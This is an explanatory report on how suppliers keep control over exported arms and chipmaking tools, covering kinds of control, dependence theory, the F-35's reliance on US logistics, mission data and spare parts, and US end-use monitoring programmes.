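# Remote disablement and supplier dependence in exported weapons and chipmaking tools

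## How can a supplier keep control of equipment after selling it?

Governments and companies that buy fighter aircraft, missile batteries and chipmaking machines from foreign suppliers legally own the equipment, but few can run it alone. A modern combat aircraft needs a supply of spare parts, regular software updates and data on the radars it is likely to meet. A machine that prints chip patterns needs visits from its maker's engineers. A satellite terminal works only with satellites that the supplier still controls. Supplier dependence is a buyer's continuing need for the seller's parts, software, data, engineers or permission in order to use what it has bought.

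Much of this dependence arises for commercial reasons. One repair depot for a whole family of aircraft costs less than a depot in every country, and a manufacturer that hands over its source code gives up income and secrets. Governments add to the dependence by requiring arms exporters to get a licence, which often carries conditions that bind the buyer long after delivery. American law, for example, requires a buyer to get the US government's consent before passing American weapons to a third country.

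Suppliers' control over equipment they have sold became widely debated in Europe in 2025. The airpower analyst Justin Bronk describes the change of mood in *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. The second Trump administration had put pressure on Ukraine, and the president had refused to rule out force against Denmark over Greenland. Politicians and voters in several countries began to ask whether Washington could switch off the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many allies fly.

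### Five kinds of control

A supplier, or the government behind it, can keep a hold on exported equipment in five main ways.

- Remote disablement stops equipment from working by a command or a withheld authorisation, without physical access. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, can reportedly do this to some of them.
- Remote throttling limits what equipment can do, such as its speed or area of use, without stopping it. An example is the cap of about 160 km/h on Ukrainian drones using Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, which The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported in October 2026.
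- A support cut-off withdraws parts, updates, data or servicing, after which equipment degrades over time. Iran lost American support for its F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution.
- Refusal of permission leaves equipment in working order but forbids the buyer to re-export or modify it. Switzerland in 2022 refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine.
- Monitoring tells the supplier where equipment is and how the buyer uses it. When the exporting government checks that a buyer holds, secures and uses equipment as the sale agreement requires, the practice is called end-use monitoring. American officials, for instance, count certain exported missiles by serial number.

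Some cases fit more than one category. In 2020 Canada blocked exports of parts for Turkish drones. Bekdil (2020), in *Canadian block on drone parts shows Turkey's defense industry still not independent*, took the block as proof that Turkey still had to import key technologies for weapons it designed itself. The block was formally a refusal of permission, but it also cut off support for any factory waiting for the parts.

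Services that run on the supplier's own computers are another awkward case. Reiners (2026) recounts in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. Those users lost the service completely, even though they owned no equipment that anyone could disable.

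The table compares the five in their typical form. Particular equipment can depart from it a good deal.

| Kind of control | Speed of effect | Depth of effect | Reversibility | Visibility to others | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disablement | Minutes to days | Total | High, unless the command causes damage | Users notice at once; the cause may stay unclear | Company has the means; government may order it |
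| Remote throttling | Minutes to days | Partial, though it can rule out a whole use | High | Users notice quickly; outsiders may not | Company has the means; government may order it |
| Support cut-off | Weeks to years | Grows with time | Partial; lost upkeep and skills return slowly | Public if an embargo, hard to prove if deliveries merely slip | Usually government, through export licences |
| Refusal of permission | Immediate for the planned transfer or change | Narrow; existing use continues | High | Often public, since a third party is waiting | Government |
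| Monitoring | None on operation | None by itself | Access can end; knowledge gained remains | Buyer usually knows of inspections, less often of data collection | Government, sometimes with company data |

Reversibility matters because a supplier that can lift a restriction in an afternoon can offer to do so in a negotiation, and can easily reimpose it later. Ten days after the Starshield cap, some Ukrainian drones were flying at nearly 250 miles an hour (about 400 km/h), according to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *Speed of Starshield Satellite Network Is Improving* (2026). By mid-November there were renewed limits, according to the headline of SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). A government that resumes deliveries of engine parts after five years cannot restore an air force nearly as quickly.

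The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in for any actual event, because the company usually holds the technical means, the government usually holds the legal authority, and outsiders see only the result. In the Starshield case, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who said the order came from the White House, while *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that SpaceX's chief Elon Musk, Kyiv and the White House gave conflicting explanations. Without knowing who imposed a restriction, a buyer cannot tell whom to bargain with.

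### How dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade creates political influence. Its best-known case is Nazi Germany's trade with the small countries of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Hirschman distinguished two effects. The supply effect is the strength a country gains directly from imports, above all those useful in war. The influence effect comes from the power to stop trading. A partner that would suffer if trade stopped has reason to stay on good terms, even if nobody makes a threat.

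The size of the influence effect depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to find a replacement. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Ending that trade would have severely disrupted Bulgaria's economy but barely affected Germany's.

Exported equipment fits this account well, and its buyers often find it harder to replace their trading partner than Bulgarian farmers did. An air force that has trained its pilots and mechanics on one aircraft, and bought weapons to fit it, may need a decade or more to switch to another, while the manufacturer loses only one of several customers.

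Dependence also prompts efforts to end it. In *Beyond asymmetry*, written some thirty years after his 1945 book, Hirschman criticized the book for stopping at the imbalance itself. The weaker country gives the relationship far more attention than the stronger one does, so it may work harder to end its dependence than the stronger country works to preserve it. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, applies the 1945 book to the present. The United States has leverage because of its large market and its lead in high technology, and governments elsewhere are stockpiling rare earths and trying to make more of their own semiconductors.

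Hirschman's theory concerns pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks, meaning sets of actors (nodes) and the connections between them. It starts from the premise that economic networks tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers prefer to join the node that already has the most connections, because a service with many users is worth more and because a busy node learns faster. After some years a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and a single user gains little by leaving alone. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries when it began in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

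A state with physical or legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can read the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Of the five kinds of control, monitoring resembles the panopticon effect, and the other four are ways of using a chokepoint.

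In this account, a state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to act. The United States had such laws and agencies for financial messaging, provided its European allies agreed. It could also collect data from American internet firms on a huge scale, but it had no domestic institutions that could make those firms cut off other countries. The obstacle is different in the oil market, which has so many sellers that there is no single point to control.

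Farrell and Newman distinguish hub power from two-sided dependence, and exported equipment involves both. A fleet of fighters mostly involves two-sided dependence. Chipmaking is closer to hub power, because every producer of the most advanced chips relies on ASML for one essential machine. That machine contains both American and European technology, so more than one government has a claim to decide who may buy or maintain it.

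In their network theory, Farrell and Newman share Hirschman's later worry that targets may escape. Targets of a chokepoint may try to isolate themselves or build a rival network. For example, the US decision to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, from global supply chains appears to have made the Chinese government rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman add that American allies would do more damage by defecting than rivals would, because European states control important nodes themselves or could credibly build alternatives. Most foreign owners of F-35s are also American allies.

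### Capability, degradation and leverage

Public debate about "kill switches" tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The first claim is that a capability exists, meaning the supplier can send a command, withhold a code or stop a shipment. Technical documents, contract terms or a demonstration can settle this. An official denial is some evidence against it, but officials may be denying only the narrowest version of the claim.

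The second claim is that using the capability would degrade the equipment. Whether it would depends on how many spare parts the buyer has, whether local engineers can improvise, and how soon the equipment must be ready for combat. A supplier can degrade equipment without a remote switch. Bronk writes that the F-35 has no kill switch, but that an American refusal to provide parts, software, mission data or maintenance could quickly make a fleet less effective and eventually unusable.

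The third claim is that the buyer would change its policy as a result. Leverage is a supplier's ability to change a buyer's policy by using or threatening a cut-off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, includes leverage in the definition of weaponized interdependence, as a "bargaining advantage" that an actor draws from its position in a network. Damage to equipment is at most a means to that advantage. The buyer may still refuse to change its policy, either because it cares more about the policy than about the aircraft or because it expects the supplier to cut it off whatever it does, so it would gain nothing by giving way.

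Cutting off customers can also hurt the supplier. Reiners argues that European fears after the Anthropic order were overblown, because the order was a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and a White House determined to coerce allies could do so with less harm to itself than by shutting off the services of its most profitable companies. That is a good reason to doubt that Washington was seeking leverage on that occasion, but it is a weaker guide to what a future administration might do. The episode still affected policy in Europe, where support grew for reducing reliance on American technology.

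Leverage is also the hardest of the three to observe. If a government quietly drops a plan because it fears losing its supply of spare parts, outsiders have nothing to record. The absence of cut-offs is therefore weak evidence that suppliers lack influence. A visible cut-off may also mean that the threat had already failed. A buyer under pressure over its weapons is often under pressure over much else, too. Bronk points out that if the United States were willing to ground an ally's F-35s in wartime, it would also be withholding its own forces, which most NATO members depend on for critical missions. If the ally gave way, it would be hard to tell how much the pressure over its aircraft had contributed.

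### Exit cost

People who design international agreements on AI are interested in this kind of dependence because members may want to leave. Finke (2026), for instance, sketches terms in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that permit withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. If a state relies on other members for its AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres, withdrawing could mean losing access to new chips, servicing or rented computing. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a proposed treaty article with commentary, treats the freedom to make and hold chips without a protective response from other states as a reason to join, and suggests that members could deny outsiders remote access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It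 argues that chip production is so concentrated that only a small group of states would need to take an active part. Other proposals would put the control inside the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that can verify how a chip is used and enforce rules on it. These proposals all rely on a concentration of manufacturing that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects to be temporary. Even a large loss of computing will not keep a state in an agreement if it expects to gain more by leaving.

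## Can the United States switch off another country's F-35s?

No public evidence shows that the United States can disable another country's F-35 by sending it a command. But Washington can withhold most of the support the jet needs to keep flying and be useful in combat. Without that support, a fleet would deteriorate, though it is hard to say how fast.

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 and Pratt & Whitney supplies its engine; both companies are American. More than 1,100 of the jets were in service with 16 armed forces by March 2025, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025). The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office (JPO) manages support for both American and foreign fleets.

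### The kill-switch claim and its denials

Rumours of a hidden switch that could disable the F-35 existed before 2025, but they spread much further in March of that year, shortly after Washington paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article on the American defence news site TWZ, lists Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom among the countries whose media took up the idea. Some users on X claimed that the jet's eight million lines of code concealed a backdoor. Others urged Canada to cancel its order, which it soon put under review. TWZ found no evidence that any F-35 in service has such a switch, and neither TWZ nor The Aviationist cites a document, an engineer or an incident in support of the claim.

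Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, told the German newspaper *Bild* that Berlin might consider cancelling its contract if Washington restricted German F-35s as it had restricted Ukraine's F-16s. This more modest worry does not depend on a hidden switch. In November 2026, *Allies fear relying on US after Starshield disruption showed 'kill switch' threat* (Nerozzi, 2026) reported that problems with Ukraine's satellite service had renewed it.

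Officials quickly denied that the jets could be switched off remotely. On 5 March 2025 General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, told the newspaper La Dernière Heure that "we have no indication that this is possible". Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could control or block the jet remotely, for example by interfering with its electronics. It added that Switzerland could use its weapons in its own defence without anyone's consent. On 8 March Lockheed Martin referred journalists by email to the Belgian and Swiss statements. When TWZ asked the JPO about procedures for disconnecting a country from the programme, the office replied with general praise for the partnership. On 18 March it said outright that "there is no kill switch".

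These statements are not equally informative. Vansina reported only that Belgium had seen no sign of a switch. The Swiss ministry was categorical, but its confidence probably rested largely on what the Americans had told it. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be 'Jailbroken'* (2026) lists the few countries that reportedly have access to the source code or have been offered it, and Switzerland is not among them. Lockheed Martin knows the code, yet in that email it relied on its customers' word. The JPO is in a position to know and its denial is unequivocal, but it has an interest in selling the aircraft.

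Public information about the jet's design gives the denials some support. The logistics network is the most obvious route for a shutdown command, and The Aviationist reports that it does not connect to the aircraft's operational controls. But TWZ has long warned that hackers could use the network to insert false information or disrupt some F-35 operations, and it leaves open whether the United States could do the same. Doing so would breach contracts and might endanger other F-35s, including American ones. On present evidence, a dedicated switch probably does not exist.

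That conclusion does little to rule out dependence, as some of the officials who issued the denials acknowledged. Vansina said in the same remarks that the programme relies on worldwide logistics, with spare parts circulating between the countries that fly the jet. The Swiss ministry wrote in the same press release that Switzerland could be fully independent of foreign manufacturers only if it developed its weapons entirely at home, which the ministry called unrealistic. The JPO's assurance that it "remains committed" to supporting every user describes a policy that a later administration could change.

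### The logistics network

F-35 mechanics originally used the Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS, to find out which parts were wearing out, order replacements and record their work. The system also holds training material and technical manuals, and the jet can radio its condition ahead so that parts and technicians are ready when it lands. Crews load each mission's plan through the same network and afterwards use it to download what the aircraft's sensors recorded.

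The data passes through three levels. In an account reposted on the forum DefenceTalk, a Lockheed Martin manager said that each squadron has its own server, which reports to a national server. The national server stores the country's sovereign data and passes information on to a single global unit, which handles orders for spare parts and analyses reliability. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that all data from the American fleet ran through one entry point to one main unit, with no backup for either, and that a failure "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline".

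The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN, which runs on cloud software and newer hardware. The transition has been slow and was still under way in February 2026. The JPO installed the first 14 hardware kits between July 2021 and January 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 JPO Finishes First Phase in Overhauling Logistics System* (2022). When DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, assessed the programme, the new hardware was still running ALIS software.

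ODIN is supposed to be less centralised than ALIS, partly because foreign customers disliked how much data ALIS sent to the United States. But DOT&E found that ODIN still depends on the same unit, national and enterprise levels as ALIS. Several countries have also built firewalls to limit the sensitive national data that reaches the United States, but these don't help a squadron that can no longer order parts.

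Fortune (2016) reported that Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, then head of the JPO, said the jets could fly for at least 30 days without a connection to ALIS, the F-35's logistics system. He had earlier called the system "the brains and blood" of the weapon, and POGO, a Washington watchdog group, mocked the change in his position.

Bogdan's official figure of 30 days is a weak guide to a political cut-off. It is ten years old, and he was answering concerns about faulty software, at a time when nobody proposed to stop the supply of parts as well. The manager quoted on DefenceTalk said a squadron's server could store data for about 30 days before it had to reconnect, so both men may have meant the same storage limit. If so, nothing would happen to the aircraft itself on day 31. The squadron would have a growing backlog of records it could not send, and an air force at war might well keep flying.

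### Mission data files

An F-35 loads a mission data file before flight so that it can recognise and respond to threats in a given region. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman calls the file the jet's "electronic battle manual". The aircraft's sensors pick up radar signals and other traces, and its software compares them with the characteristics stored in the file. This lets the jet identify a target while giving off few signals of its own. The software also uses the file to plot what pilots call the "blue line", the route on which enemy radars are least likely to see the aircraft.

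The files need constant revision. After a flight, crews download the data the sensors collected, pilots review how well the file performed, and programmers use the data and the reviews to improve the next version.

Most of this programming for foreign air forces takes place in the United States. The US Air Force runs a Partner Support Complex that programs and tests mission data for 11 countries, including the United Kingdom, Italy, Norway, Japan and Poland. Those 11 countries pay the whole cost. US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, and US security rules allow only US citizens to do certain tasks. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom also have a joint reprogramming laboratory, with a staff of about 90, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

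Foreign personnel help produce mission data files. The Italian Air Force produced the first file for its own fleet in 2022, but it did so within an American system, and Washington has resisted letting even Britain, its closest ally, build a separate one. According to Sweetman, Britain asked for its own laboratory, repeated the request formally in 2006 and received a final refusal in 2009. In Sweetman's account, the Americans reasoned that partners had committed themselves to the programme and would assume that the United States would always act in good faith.

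If the updates stopped, the last file would still work, and a squadron could presumably keep loading it from its own server. The jet would recognise the same radars as before but do worse against anything new. Pilots might notice little difference for months in peacetime over familiar territory, but in a war the enemy would change its radars and move its missile batteries, and the file could be out of date within days. Sweetman says that wartime updates need to be "rapid and frequent" but does not say how frequent. The harm would depend largely on how fast the enemy adapted, which neither Washington nor the buyer controls.

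### Spare parts and repair depots

In peacetime, losing the supply of spare parts would probably be the most damaging effect of a cut-off. F-35 users share a pool of parts, along with most repair depots and training, instead of each keeping a complete stock. Warehouses around the world send parts where they are needed. In 2012 the programme decided that the US government would own every part in the pool until it was installed on an aircraft, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The spares a foreign air force holds may therefore legally belong to the US government.

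GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, puts the pool of spare parts at about 26 million, worth some $31 billion and spread over more than 700 sites. The Pentagon's records of them are inaccurate and incomplete. In March 2026 the JPO still did not know what had happened to lost parts worth over $85 million that GAO had reported three years earlier. In a dispute, who physically held a part would probably matter more than who legally owned it. A buyer could keep and use the spares already on its territory, and Washington might not know exactly how many there were.

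Those spares might not last long, because the programme is short of parts even when everyone is cooperating. GAO found that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 per cent of the time in fiscal year 2021 but only 44 per cent in 2025. The share of time they could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent. Air Force officials blamed the 2025 decline on scarce parts, corrosion work and new jets that arrived unfit for missions because of software delays.

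The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Contractor Performance* (DoD OIG, 2025) used a different measure and found that American F-35s were available to fly only half the time in fiscal year 2024. Aviation Today (2026) quotes the audit's finding that squadrons "are also cannibalizing parts to keep aircraft flying", meaning that mechanics take parts from one jet to repair another.

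These figures describe the American fleet, and some foreign fleets may do better, but they still give an idea of how little slack there is. If a buyer with 40 jets had the same rate as the Americans in 2025, about 18 would be fit for some kind of mission at any moment, before any cut-off began. The other 22 could serve as a source of parts, but shortages tend to involve the same few items, so a grounded jet may lack the same part that another jet needs. A 2025 study by the prime contractor found 48 parts for which suppliers lacked enough capacity. GAO has found that some of these parts, such as the cockpit canopy, are among the main reasons jets cannot fly missions.

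F-35 operators also depend on outside help for repairs. Many of the jet's electronic units are sealed for export-control reasons and have to be sent to designated facilities. TWZ writes that the user's own country has "no knowledge base whatsoever" for this work. Repairing the stealth coating also takes special equipment. Even the US military lacks much of the technical data. Its mechanics cannot repair some corrosion without contractors, and the JPO has dropped planned maintenance projects because the data cost too much or negotiations took too long. A foreign air force that tried to reverse-engineer the jet after a cut-off would have to maintain it without contractors' help, which the US military, the F-35's biggest customer, has not managed to do.

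TWZ expects that a fleet without support would "quickly start to become unusable", and that smuggling or the grey market could hardly replace that support. RUSI's Justin Bronk expects "rapid degradation". Neither gives a number of days or months, and how long the fleet lasted would depend on the buyer's stocks and how much it flew its jets. A country that kept most of its jets on the ground could preserve a small force for much longer than one fighting a war.

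The shortage also makes it possible to put pressure on a buyer quietly. When a part is scarce, the programme's allocation rules determine which air force gets the next one. The JPO is rewriting those rules as part of a recovery plan that calls for an extra $13.7 billion by 2031. A buyer whose orders slipped down the queue would find it hard to tell political pressure from the usual delays. The programme's nearly 100 cost-sharing rules offer some protection, since nobody may set them aside without the consent of the participants affected, but they govern who pays and do not guarantee delivery.

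### Software upgrades

The United States manages the F-35's software, and buyers wait for new versions. A jet that stopped receiving them would still fly and fight, but it would not get new weapons, better sensors or security patches. The Aviationist compares it to an old smartphone that makes calls but cannot run new applications.

An F-35 cut off from software updates would also keep its existing faults, because a buyer without access to the source code could not fix them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* cites a finding by Pentagon testers that instability in the mission systems can force pilots to reset them in flight, which could be awkward in combat.

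Upgrades can also be late or faulty without any political motive. The Aviationist reported in March 2026 that, according to the Pentagon's testers, Lockheed Martin delivered no combat-capable jets with Technical Refresh 3, a package of new computing hardware and software, in fiscal year 2025. The US Air Force also has to wait for working software, so a late upgrade to another country's jets is poor evidence that Washington is punishing that country.

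### How long would a cut-off fleet last?

The table lists the links and adds satellite communications, which TWZ thinks Washington might also withhold from a country it had expelled from the programme. Times marked "inferred" are based on how the link works rather than on an official's or analyst's estimate.

| What the US withholds | What the buyer loses | How soon it matters | Basis for the timing |
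|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to ALIS or ODIN | Central parts orders, shared maintenance records, new mission data sent through the network | After at least 30 days | Official: Bogdan, about software outages |
| Mission data updates | Recognition of new or altered threats, and safe routes past them | Days or weeks in war, perhaps months in peace | Inferred; Sweetman says only that wartime updates are frequent |
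| Spare parts | Repairs, and then one aircraft after another | Weeks to months | Inferred; TWZ and Bronk say that decline would be fast |
| Depot repair | Sealed electronics and other units that the buyer cannot fix | Months | Inferred |
| Software upgrades | New weapons, fixes and security patches | Months to years | Inferred; The Aviationist expects gradual obsolescence |
| Satellite communications and data links | Contact beyond the horizon and shared targeting data | At once | Inferred |

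These losses would compound each other. A jet without a working canopy is of no use even if its mission data file is current, and an airworthy jet with an old file may be too vulnerable to send against modern air defences. The fleet could therefore lose its ability to fight a well-armed enemy long before the last aircraft stopped flying. Washington already has a veto over one German mission, whatever happens to the jets. Germany chose the F-35 largely to carry American nuclear bombs, which stay in American custody until shortly before use.

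### Could a buyer manage alone?

Israel has come closest to operating the F-35 independently of the United States. It negotiated the right to fly its F-35I jets outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install Israeli software and carry out its own depot-level maintenance. No other operator is known to have comparable terms. Israel also has a specially equipped test aircraft, while all other operators rely on testing by a US-based force.

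The Israeli arrangement shows that much of the dependence is a condition of sale, since nothing in the aircraft's design prevented Washington from allowing an ally its own software and depots. Israel still depends on spare parts from abroad, although TWZ writes that it seems to have some additional access to them. The US Air Force also lists Israel among the countries that pay the Partner Support Complex for mission data work, so Israel appears to use at least some of that service. A long cut-off would hurt Israel too, but its mechanics and programmers would start from a much better position than any other buyer's.

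The Netherlands has no such deal, and the F-35 is its only fighter. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a radio station's podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that an operator could get round the manufacturer's restrictions and install its own software. He said he should not be discussing the subject and gave no details.

Outsiders cannot check the claim. The Aviationist notes that it may have been speculation that nobody in the Dutch government had tested. The Netherlands is not known to have had direct access to the source code. Changing the restrictions would be much easier than writing reliable new software for a combat aircraft, which takes the original manufacturers' knowledge, and the Dutch may lack it. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, accepts that the idea may be technically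 feasible but doubts that an operator could recreate the mission planning that comes with American support.

Even if Tuinman is right, new software would help only with the lack of upgrades, the last and slowest of the jet's software problems to take effect. The buyer would still lack spare parts, which is the bigger problem, and probably fresh mission data. Tampering with the jets would also invite legal action by Lockheed Martin and might provoke the cut-off the buyer feared, if Washington had not already imposed one.

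In the same interview, Tuinman also spoke of "mutual dependency" and said that even without updates the F-35 would remain better than other types of fighter. That is plausible as long as the jets are in good repair. His point about mutual dependency deserves more attention, because the United States needs its partners' factories.

Companies in many countries make F-35 parts, and the American fleet draws on the same pool of parts as other countries' fleets. Inkstick reported that the Pentagon's inspector general complained that the department had not fully assessed the risks of this arrangement, including its reliance on foreign sources. American squadrons are already stripping jets for parts, so the loss of a foreign supplier could ground more of them. Partners also have some commercial leverage. Lockheed Martin expects around 600 F-35s in Europe by 2035, and cutting off one ally would give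 the others a reason to buy elsewhere. *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019) reports, based on Pentagon documents, that two countries once threatened to leave because of the programme's problems.

But the dependence is lopsided. Foreign manufacturers deliver their parts to a common pool and do not choose who receives them. According to The Aviationist, several governments resisted campaigns to stop their F-35 parts from reaching Israel because they had no practical way to exclude a single customer. The United States manages the pool and can exclude a customer, as it did with Turkey in 2019. European assembly lines do not remove this dependence, because they need components shipped from America.

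Commercial ties can also favour Washington. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, called the relationship a two-way street and noted that BAE Systems, the British arms company, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023, compared with 26 per cent in Britain. The American programmes need BAE, but those figures also suggest that the company would lose a great deal if the relationship broke down. A partner that stopped its exports in retaliation would make a cut-off more damaging for Washington, but it would also reduce supplies to its own allies and still have no source for the parts that only American factories make.

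## What does monitoring of exported arms find, and what follows from a violation?

American officials around the world check whether buyers of American weapons keep to the terms of sale, and American law gives Washington grounds to stop supplying a buyer that breaks them. The checks show fairly reliably whether a weapon is still in its storeroom, but much less about how the buyer uses it. On the public record, even a confirmed violation seldom leads to a serious penalty.

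### The law and the two programmes

Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to run a programme for monitoring exported weapons. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), the programme must give reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that buyers use the weapons only for authorised purposes, do not pass them on without permission, and keep them secure. The contract for a sale, called a letter of offer and acceptance, usually sets out the details. If it does not specify the permitted uses, the act limits the buyer to a short list that includes internal security and legitimate self-defence.

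The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme monitors weapons that American companies sell abroad under licence. The department's *End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles and Defense Services Commercial Exports FY 2017* cites section 40A as Blue Lantern's legal basis. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Blue Lantern is in the policy office of the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the directorate that also licenses the exports.

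On paper, a buyer loses eligibility for further American weapons if the president or Congress determines that it committed a "substantial" violation, measured by the quantity of arms or the gravity of the consequences. It stays ineligible until the president finds that the violation has ended and receives assurances that it will not recur. The president can let cash sales and earlier orders continue by certifying that a halt would significantly harm American security, but Congress can override the certification with a joint resolution.

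### An enhanced inspection

Most equipment sold through the US government gets only light checks. Military staff at each embassy must carry out at least one routine check per quarter, and they can do it during other work, such as a visit to a base where mechanics are servicing American helicopters. Sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, get what the Pentagon calls enhanced monitoring.

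Enhanced monitoring begins before delivery. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon agency that runs Golden Sentry, set out the current rules in its memo *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026). American inspectors must certify the buyer's storage site, with a few exceptions such as night-vision devices and sites in war zones. If the site falls short of the standard, the buyer must fix the fault or put a substitute measure in place before it receives anything.

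After delivery, embassy staff inspect the site and count the weapons once a year. They check the physical security, including whether a door has the required type of lock, and compare the serial number on each item with their records. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if he found a broken seal, examined the missile for signs of tampering. In another country, a count showed that some night-vision devices were missing. Pentagon rules require staff to report any potential violation immediately to the State Department, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency and the regional military command.

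By checking serial numbers, inspectors can confirm that the buyer had a missile on the day of the visit, but not how the buyer used an aircraft the week before. If the buyer has fired a monitored missile, inspectors find it missing from the inventory and depend largely on the buyer to explain why. GAO concluded in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect unauthorised use, and two years later the Pentagon was still working with the State Department on a study of the programme.

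The Pentagon learns of some potential violations from other sources. In its log, 12 came to light through news reports or social media, 15 through buyers' own reports, and two through intelligence channels.

Inspections are hardest in wartime, when weapons move and disappear fastest. Since 2022 the Pentagon has allowed buyers in hostile environments to count their own weapons and report the results. This keeps the records more current but relies on the buyer's honesty. Extra staff can help even during a war. The Intercept (2025) notes that early Pentagon reviews found shortfalls in tracking sensitive items in Ukraine, and later ones found marked improvement after Washington expanded monitoring and hired more people.

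### The audit of monitoring in Israel

In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published the *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). According to the Dayton Daily News, US embassy staff had up-to-date checks on only 44 per cent of the sensitive items available for inspection in November 2024. Checks on the other 56 per cent were more than 30 days overdue. Even before the Hamas attack of October 2023, only 69 per cent of items had up-to-date checks.

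The staff also lost track of items that Israel had deployed or used. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions between October 2023 and April 2024, because much of the equipment was already in action. According to the Jerusalem Post, the audit attributes this to State Department travel restrictions, too few staff and a fast-changing security situation. The public version of the audit withholds the types of weapon involved.

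These findings are not evidence that Israel misused or lost the weapons, and the inspector general warns against that inference. Most of the lapses described in the audit were American. Neither US Central Command nor the Defense Security Cooperation Agency had inspected the embassy office responsible for the checks, though both have since agreed to do so. When it announced the audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General noted that it had earlier found similar weaknesses in Iraq and Ukraine.

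Supplies continued in the meantime, and between October 2023 and August 2025 the Pentagon notified Congress of more than $20 billion in arms sales to Israel. In practice, further sales evidently did not depend on up-to-date inspections.

### Blue Lantern's results

Blue Lantern officials spend more time checking whether a buyer is genuine than counting weapons. They may check before granting a licence, before the goods leave or after the goods arrive. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the State Department's annual figures for fiscal year 2024 in *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* and for 2025 in *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

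| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks begun | 292, in 70 countries | More than 390, in 82 countries |
| Cases closed | 341 | More than 350 |
| Unfavourable results | 123 (36 per cent) | 27 per cent |
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about a foreign party, or an unreliable one | 27 | 29 |
| Order or receipt of goods unconfirmed | 10 | 20 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
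| Existence of foreign party unconfirmed | 1 | 9 |

The State Department aims its checks at risky cases, so these rates do not apply to American arms exports as a whole. It keeps a watch list of about 295,000 entities and uses it to flag licence applications for a possible check. The fall from 36 to 27 per cent could mean that buyers behaved better or that officials picked different cases. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from about 17 to 50 per cent, but the region accounted for only 4 per cent of the checks begun in 2025, or roughly 16.

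An unfavourable result also does not prove that weapons were diverted. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for such a result in both years, and in 2024 only four cases involved unauthorised re-export or transfer. A company that ignores an embassy's questions may be hiding a diversion or may just be badly run.

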